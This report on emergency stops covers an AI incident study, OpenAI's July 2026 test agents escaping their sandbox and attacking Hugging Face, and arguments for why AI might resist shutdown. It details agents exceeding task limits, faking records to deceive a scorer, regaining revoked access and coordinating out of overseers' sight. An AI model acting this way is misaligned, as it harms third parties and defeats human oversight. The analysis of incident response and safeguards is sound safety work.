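The term "legal authority" can be misleading, because an operator usually has the right to switch off its own system. Often the missing element was a duty to do so, or someone else's power to insist on it. Such a case could also count as a stop that was available but unused, and the models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents. Perez classified the stop as available when no other rule settled the matter, which works against his argument.

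The missing element depended on the kind of harm. Legal authority was missing in 92% of the gaps involving economic harm, 90% of those involving societal harm and 83% of those involving false or harmful information. It was missing in only 20% of the gaps involving physical harm, where the missing element was usually technology. However, 18 of the 51 physical cases with missing technology involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of those 18 concerned self-harm or bad medical advice.

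It also depended on how independently the system acted. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with limited supervision, which is close to what "autonomous system" means. The counts below are calculated from his totals and percentages.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
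| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez counts 47 agentic incidents in which a stop was available but nobody used it, and 35 in which a stop was possible but absent. These counts do not support his conclusion that the technical capacity to stop agentic systems was usually missing, though his rule for doubtful cases may have inflated the 47.

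Agentic systems were also the most likely to be stopped, at 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The figures are of little use for understanding AI agents like Yue's, since 23 of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

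### How reliable is the study?

The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its values were modest, at 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, although kappa can understate agreement when most answers fall into one category.

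Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that the models had agreed on, chosen mainly from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the classification of five.

These problems do little to weaken the finding that most reported incidents had no stop. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 83% had no stop. If Perez had settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall figure would have risen to 86%.

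The finding about legal authority is much less secure. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. He reasoned that victims mainly lacked a law requiring someone to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. But he also noted in the instructions that no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance, which is a reason to call the gap technical.

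Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%, and missing technology would become the more common problem. In a milder check, Perez reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which lowered the legal share to 68%. He acknowledges that the result depends heavily on how one classifies this kind of harm.

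Only two of the 1,213 incidents were recorded as a system resisting a stop, and both are open to dispute. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over, and Perez's own data list the incident as a successful technical stop.

The other case is from 2025, when the chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Perez writes that it resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If that is right, Grok was following instructions rather than resisting them. Perez's copy of the database dates from May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

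## What happened when OpenAI lost control of its test agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack but did not halt the tests until 19 and 20 July, about a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to know the limit of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. It relied on the isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain the agents.

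OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

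### Warnings before the attack

The first signs came in May. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, an agent in training left a note on an internal server on 12 May, asking other agents for a file it needed. The server was only meant to supply software, but more agents found the notes, and it turned into a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time. The report does not mention OpenAI stopping the agents in response.

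On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI had noticed the problem and found its source, so the failure came in deciding what to do. The report gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps signs of hacking seemed normal during a hacking test, much as workers at La Porte attributed their gas alarms to the repair.

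The agents continued until their heavy use of the server made it fail late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It also paused some evaluations while it built a replacement server and blocked the flaw. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

This partial shutdown dealt with one server and one flaw. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it on 27 June. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, within hours of the restart, agents reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board.

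### Hugging Face ends the attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests.

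At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, because the agents had not mentioned that many of them would run out of budget at the same time. The attack may therefore have lost most of its force before anyone decided to stop it.

On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to cut off their access to a customer's computing environment that they had taken over. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

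Hugging Face could act without knowing who was responsible, because it only had to close its own systems. But this did not stop the agents at their source, and OpenAI's tests ran for another six days.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was about agents attacking its internal systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some belonged to the security tool that had raised the alert.

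On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI stopped the system in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs already under way |
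| 20 July | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
| By 23 July | Received reports that all work using this family of research models had shut down, and locked away the model files |
| 25 July | Ended training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found and shut down a leftover copy from the same family |

The first two stages ended the test, but the models could still run in other projects. The reports of 23 July that all work had stopped seem to have been premature, since some work ended only on 25 July and a copy was still in use on 29 July. The process took ten days from the first alert.

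Responders also had to remove what the agents had left behind, including 22 administrator accounts, because it could still be dangerous after a run ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model had used material from the earlier attack to regain administrator access.

OpenAI says it is developing tools that can find and halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. Its responders apparently had no such tools in July.

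### How many agents took part?

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But more than 90% of the agents active on it during the attack took part. OpenAI's report did not give the number of attackers, but the company confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

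These counts are probably close to the truth. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that they had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They are less certain about what the agents did and why.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the events of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the shutdown itself, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and they had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and removed some details of how it had trained the model.

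The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught them making errors and could not rule out that they had misrepresented some findings. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the attacking agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

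### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The agents were trying to get a better test score. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked for the whole test. But their messages and reasoning show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

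OpenAI's scoring did not involve reading the transcripts, although the agents had expected it to. They could therefore have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Hugging Face instead explained the agents' behavior as a search for the solutions to their tasks, and OpenAI's report also describes them as searching for solutions online. The account by Wijk and colleagues is more convincing, because they could compare the agents' actions with their written reasoning, while Hugging Face saw only the actions. The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they falsified records to fool the scorer. The investigators found no case in which an agent said its purpose was to deceive human staff.

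### Did the agents resist a shutdown?

The public record does not show the agents resisting an order to shut down. Wijk and colleagues describe no attempt by the agents to prevent the mass stop on 12 July. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' access the next day, one agent considered creating a new credential but decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its access no longer worked. In its account of the shutdown from 19 July onwards, OpenAI does not describe any agent interfering.

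That is weak evidence that they would have accepted an order to shut down, because the independent investigation covered nothing after 13 July. The agents also gave themselves extra accounts and regained access that OpenAI had taken away. Both actions could make a system harder to stop, even if nobody has ordered it to shut down.

Earlier in the year, another group of OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backup copies, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. They were preserving their messages, and the moderator had no power to shut the agents down.

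### What do lawmakers say OpenAI withheld?

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Researchers believe those agents had permission to use the internet, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The episode was therefore not a sandbox escape, but it made lawmakers doubt that OpenAI had disclosed everything relevant.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that its answers to his earlier questions were insufficient. He said it had not released its logs or the exact instructions given to the agents. According to his letter, it had not said how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He also asked about reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that monitoring systems had been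 disconnected during earlier tests.

Casar says that OpenAI let evaluations continue after both the 27 June and 5 July alerts. This is accurate for June but too strong for July, when OpenAI paused some evaluations for up to two days.

Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of restricting the independent investigation to about a week of data. He asked for a list of all incidents in which agents had escaped, and asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee had learned of them. Wijk and colleagues were more positive about their access, saying that OpenAI supplied extra data several times and that its staff were cooperative. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI chose the period but shared material generously within it.

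Senator Hawley opened his own investigation the following day. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after detecting the behaviour.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had made 27 of them public by then, according to International Business Times UK, which notes that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested the allegations.

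OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to the two published reports and said it had notified the organisations affected. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

### A failure of alignment, security or incident response?

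The agents were misaligned, meaning that they did not behave as the people responsible for them intended. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw per task, but they joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Training had probably made this behavior more likely. OpenAI found that one agent had been rewarded after it broke into a protected area and copied the answer, and that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

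OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. An attack on this scale may be rare, but the underlying behaviour is not. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

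OpenAI later found in experiments that running agents with the harness and instructions from its public products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

In its complaint, California blames the incident mainly on failures of security and oversight. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The agents escaped again soon after the repairs of early July, which supports this view. But a sandbox has to withstand every method the agents try, and that becomes harder as they improve. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

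OpenAI's flawed incident response best explains why it did not prevent the attack. OpenAI did not know about every flaw in its sandbox, but by 5 July it knew that agents had taken over a server and were exchanging messages. Stopping the June run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs launched after testing resumed on 7 July. The more important mistake was to resume testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI lifted containment before neutralising the problem.

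OpenAI has said that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff must now pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

On 20 September, another agent in training escaped from a sandbox and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff took more than two hours to stop it by hand, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all training with tools for its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw.

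## Can people notice and act in time?

An emergency stop prevents harm only if the first four steps of the stop fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the order + time for the order to take effect < time until serious harm

The delay before a shutdown begins when the system starts to go wrong, which may be long before anyone notices. Shortening one step of the response does little if another takes most of the time. In OpenAI's September 2026 escape, for example, the reviewer's quick response could not make up for the failed automatic stop.

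### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, reconstructed that morning's events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

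Knight had installed new code in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and which no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., a new type of order activated the old function. In about 45 minutes, the function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

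That is roughly $10 million a minute. If Knight could have afforded to lose $50 million, its staff would have had about five minutes for all four steps. At the same rate, a 30-minute check before stopping would have cost about $300 million. These figures are averages, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before it cost the firm any money. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

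Once trading began, senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarm and did not show the account's limit, so staff had to know the limit already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell which source these had come from.

Knight's technicians then tried to find and repair the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the old function then began handling orders on those servers too.

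Knight's staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and they looked for the cause first, although they could have disconnected it without knowing the cause. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in 2026 without knowing whose they were.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

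### Pilots who land anyway

Clear instructions would have helped Knight's staff, but people do not always follow them. An airliner should be at the right speed and height, and lined up with the runway, by a fixed point before landing. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and airline policy calls for a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again.

Pilots abandon the landing and go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation. An earlier article by the foundation attributes a similar figure to studies by Airbus and the FAA, which also found that 3–4% of all approaches are unstable. At 4%, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and pilots continue all but about 12 of them.

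These pilots have the training and authority to stop, and a written policy requires them to. To learn why they continue, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, asked more than 2,300 pilots what they had thought, felt and done before their last such decision. The project found that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and underestimated the danger, and that managers mostly did not follow up when crews ignored the policy. Nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing, which probably reinforces the habit of continuing.

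Some of these pilots may have been right to continue. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis argue that pilots should go around only when landing is riskier. They found that the Foundation's own guidance might call for go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low.

Blajev and Curtis also estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, which is probably too high. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (about 65%) by the share of cases in which an aircraft ran off the runway that a go-around could have prevented (83%). This assumes that a go-around would work equally well against every other kind of landing accident.

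### The escalator in Somerville

A man died after his shirt caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Pressing the stop button would have carried far less risk than a go-around. More than a dozen people passed him. Two tried briefly to help, but nobody pressed the button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that the first emergency call came after about 18 minutes.

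The two people who tried to help had noticed the danger and decided to act, but they apparently did not see the button or did not think of it.

After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes, Perez notes. The passenger just ahead pressed the button, and the trapped person suffered a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June passers-by had also stopped an escalator that trapped someone by their clothing, and that firefighters and transit staff freed that person unharmed.

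These rescues do not prove that the campaign worked. News coverage of the death may have taught people about the button, and the July passenger was close enough to see what was happening. The inaction in February was also unusual. Perez cites a study of security camera footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

An emergency stop that has to work within ten seconds can't depend on someone coming over to press it, because even a prompt response takes time. At a station in Washington, a manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a passenger with a pushcart fell, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

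### How long can a person keep watch?

An operator can assign someone to watch a system full-time, but attention fades quickly when almost nothing happens. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

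People also check an automatic system less carefully once it seems predictable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked for engine faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about four-fifths of these when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed the same.

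The volunteers did much better when watching for faults was their only job. Someone who supervises an AI agent while doing other work is in the harder situation, although monitoring a simulated engine panel is quite different from reading pages of an agent's output.

### How long does it take to take over?

A person who notices an alarm still needs time to work out what is happening. Researchers have measured this delay in cars that drive themselves but sometimes hand control back to the driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over at various moments, with no emergency on the road.

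Drivers who had been watching the road typically took about four and a half seconds to take back control from an automated car, and those who had been reading took about six. Individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. At about 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in six seconds and 800 metres in 26. A designer who plans for the typical driver leaves the slowest ones without enough time. Boeing made a similar mistake when it allowed 737 MAX pilots four seconds to respond.

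People react faster when they have less warning, but they make worse decisions. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more.

Drivers in a simulator also know they are being tested. In 2018, the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

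### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed what its staff must do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Its monitoring software now checks agents' actions, and whatever reasoning it can read, for signs of trouble such as attempts to get around safeguards. According to the OpenAI technical report, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

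On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue although they had not established that it was harmless. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty should lead to a pause if the software rates the alert as severe.

The rule would have helped on 19 July, because a pause half an hour after the first alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

The rule would have been too slow for some of the events of 11 July. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to an agent at 4:38, and by 5:04 agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board. Those 26 minutes are shorter than either half hour in the rule. The rule therefore depends on the earlier warnings OpenAI expects from its new monitoring.

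The total delay can also be longer than an hour. The first half hour starts only when the software detects the problem, so any time before that adds to the delay. So does the time it takes for the order to stop to take effect.

The software may also misjudge what it reads. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

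OpenAI also wants to rely less on people. It is working on a system that would end a test if staff did not answer a page quickly. Its ultimate goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

### The case for automatic stops

With an automatic stop, the operator decides in advance by setting a limit, and a machine detects when the system crosses it. This is often the only way to act within seconds.

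Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the software that failed. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not trigger a shutdown. According to the SEC's totals, the unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. A stop tied to that limit would have acted almost immediately, although such a low limit might have interrupted normal trading.

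Stock exchanges use automatic stops called circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too far. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock index future for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Today a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts trading in US shares for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. Such halts happened four times in March 2020.

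A badly chosen limit can add to the danger. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. The authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought the breaker had made prices fall faster, because investors rushed to sell before the next halt.

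Rockets can leave people even less time to act than markets do. Many now carry a computer that tracks their position and destroys them if they leave a permitted corridor, a job that safety officers on the ground used to do. But automating this job does not make the rocket break up faster once the charges fire. When SpaceX's first full Starship rocket went out of control in April 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after the onboard system fired its explosive charges.

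### What false alarms cost

In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket about four minutes after launch because they had stopped receiving its tracking data. The rocket was flying normally, but a contractor had set up some ground equipment incorrectly. The mistake meant losing a test flight, but nobody was injured. Ending the flight was still reasonable because the officials could not tell whether the rocket was on course.

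Needless stops can also hurt people. An emergency stop halts an escalator abruptly and can make passengers fall. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranks would cause such falls. It decided to put up prominent signs only after a passenger's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones, as the 32 earlier alarms at La Porte probably did.

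### How likely must the danger be?

An operator can compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless stop and L the loss that a stop would avoid if the danger is real. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the operator regrets it only if the alarm was false. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is therefore better when

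p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose that disconnecting from the market needlessly would have cost Knight $10 million in lost business. Checking for 30 minutes before disconnecting would have cost about $300 million if the danger was real. Knight's staff should therefore have disconnected first and investigated afterwards if they thought the chance of real danger was above 10 ÷ (10 + 300), or about 3%. At that threshold, Knight would make 30 needless stops for every necessary one and break even.

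The threshold for stopping is lower when a needless stop costs less. If one cost only $100,000, a danger of about one in 3,000 would justify stopping. Operators therefore benefit from a stop that loses little work and is easy to reverse. A go-around carries its own risks, so the threshold is higher for pilots.

Even if the threshold for stopping is low, an operator may not need to stop at every alert, because false alarms may far outnumber real dangers. Suppose an AI company does 100,000 test runs, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor flags nine of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 alerts are real, and that share, 0.9%, is below the 3% threshold.

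A second check that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept all the real ones would raise the figure to about 8%, enough to justify a stop. OpenAI says its monitoring uses this principle. Detectors that need little computing power run constantly and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. But the second check has to be fast, because its time counts towards the total.

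The formula is only as reliable as its estimates. Knight could calculate its losses afterwards, but nobody can say with confidence what an escaped AI agent might do. A small error in p also matters a lot when L is very large. The formula treats each alarm separately, so C has to include the damage a needless stop does to people's trust in the next alarm.

An operator will also set its threshold for shutting a system down too high if it ignores other people's losses. In June 2026, much of the harm from continuing OpenAI's tests fell on Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have borne most of the losses from halting them.

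## Why might a system act to prevent its own shutdown?

An operator deciding whether to stop a system weighs the disadvantages of stopping it against the harm of letting it continue. A system that pursues a goal can make a similar comparison when deciding whether to let the operator stop it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot to explain why a system might resist being shut down. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off. If it picks whatever action leads to the most good chess, it will therefore try to stay switched on, even without a fear of death or a wish to live, unless its designers take precautions.

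The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so he expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, notes exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks they don't matter for most real systems.

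The argument applies only to a system that can take shutdown into account and act to prevent it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the chess positions it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to act on the outside world. This is correct for ordinary chess programs, since no move on the board can prevent a shutdown. But an AI agent that can edit files and manage servers may be able to affect its own off switch.

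The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, a system might have a reason to avoid shutdown but stronger reasons to accept it.

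### A worked example

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to a system and leaving it unfinished is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will shut the system down before it finishes. The system can rule this out by using resources worth c, such as computing time it would otherwise spend on the task.

- If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
- If it prevents the shutdown, it gets 1 − c.

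It does better by preventing the shutdown whenever 1 − c is more than 0.9, which means whenever c is below 0.1.

A designer could add a penalty P for interfering with the switch. The system then interferes only if c + P is below 0.1, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough here, even if interfering costs nothing. For a task worth V and a probability of shutdown p, the system interferes when

p × V > c + P

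The penalty of 0.2 stops working once the chance of shutdown passes 20%, and when someone is reaching for the button that chance is close to 100%. Raising the penalty to 2 fixes this for a task worth 1. But if the system then finds an opportunity worth 30, even a 10% chance of shutdown reduces its expected value by 3, which is more than the penalty. A large enough V outweighs any finite penalty. If the penalty applies only when somebody detects the interference, a one-in-ten chance of detection reduces a penalty of 2 to an expected penalty of 0.2.

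A finite penalty would be enough if V had a ceiling. For example, if nothing could be worth more than 1 to the system, a penalty above 1 that always applied would work. Another approach is to use a scale that ranks obedience above any amount of success at the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) refers to this kind of scale in its title. Either solution is easy to write into an equation, but developers don't set V and P directly in a trained AI model, and they can't reliably measure them afterwards.

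### Do most goals favour staying on?

The example assumes a goal that the system can reach only while it is running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to show mathematically how common such goals are. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

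Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. Its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four. With ten rooms instead of two, "off" gets the highest reward in 1 in 11 of the possible assignments.

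Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to states. An optimal agent ends up somewhere other than "off" in at least as many of these cases as it ends up there, and the imbalance tends to grow with the number of other states it can stay in. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive.

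The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must see the whole state of its world and act optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent values the distant future as much as the present and can never leave the shutdown state. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward assignments, not to the goals developers are likely to choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

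In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement of optimal behaviour, noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They found similar tendencies in many "retargetable" decision-making processes, meaning those that someone can direct at different goals by changing a setting.

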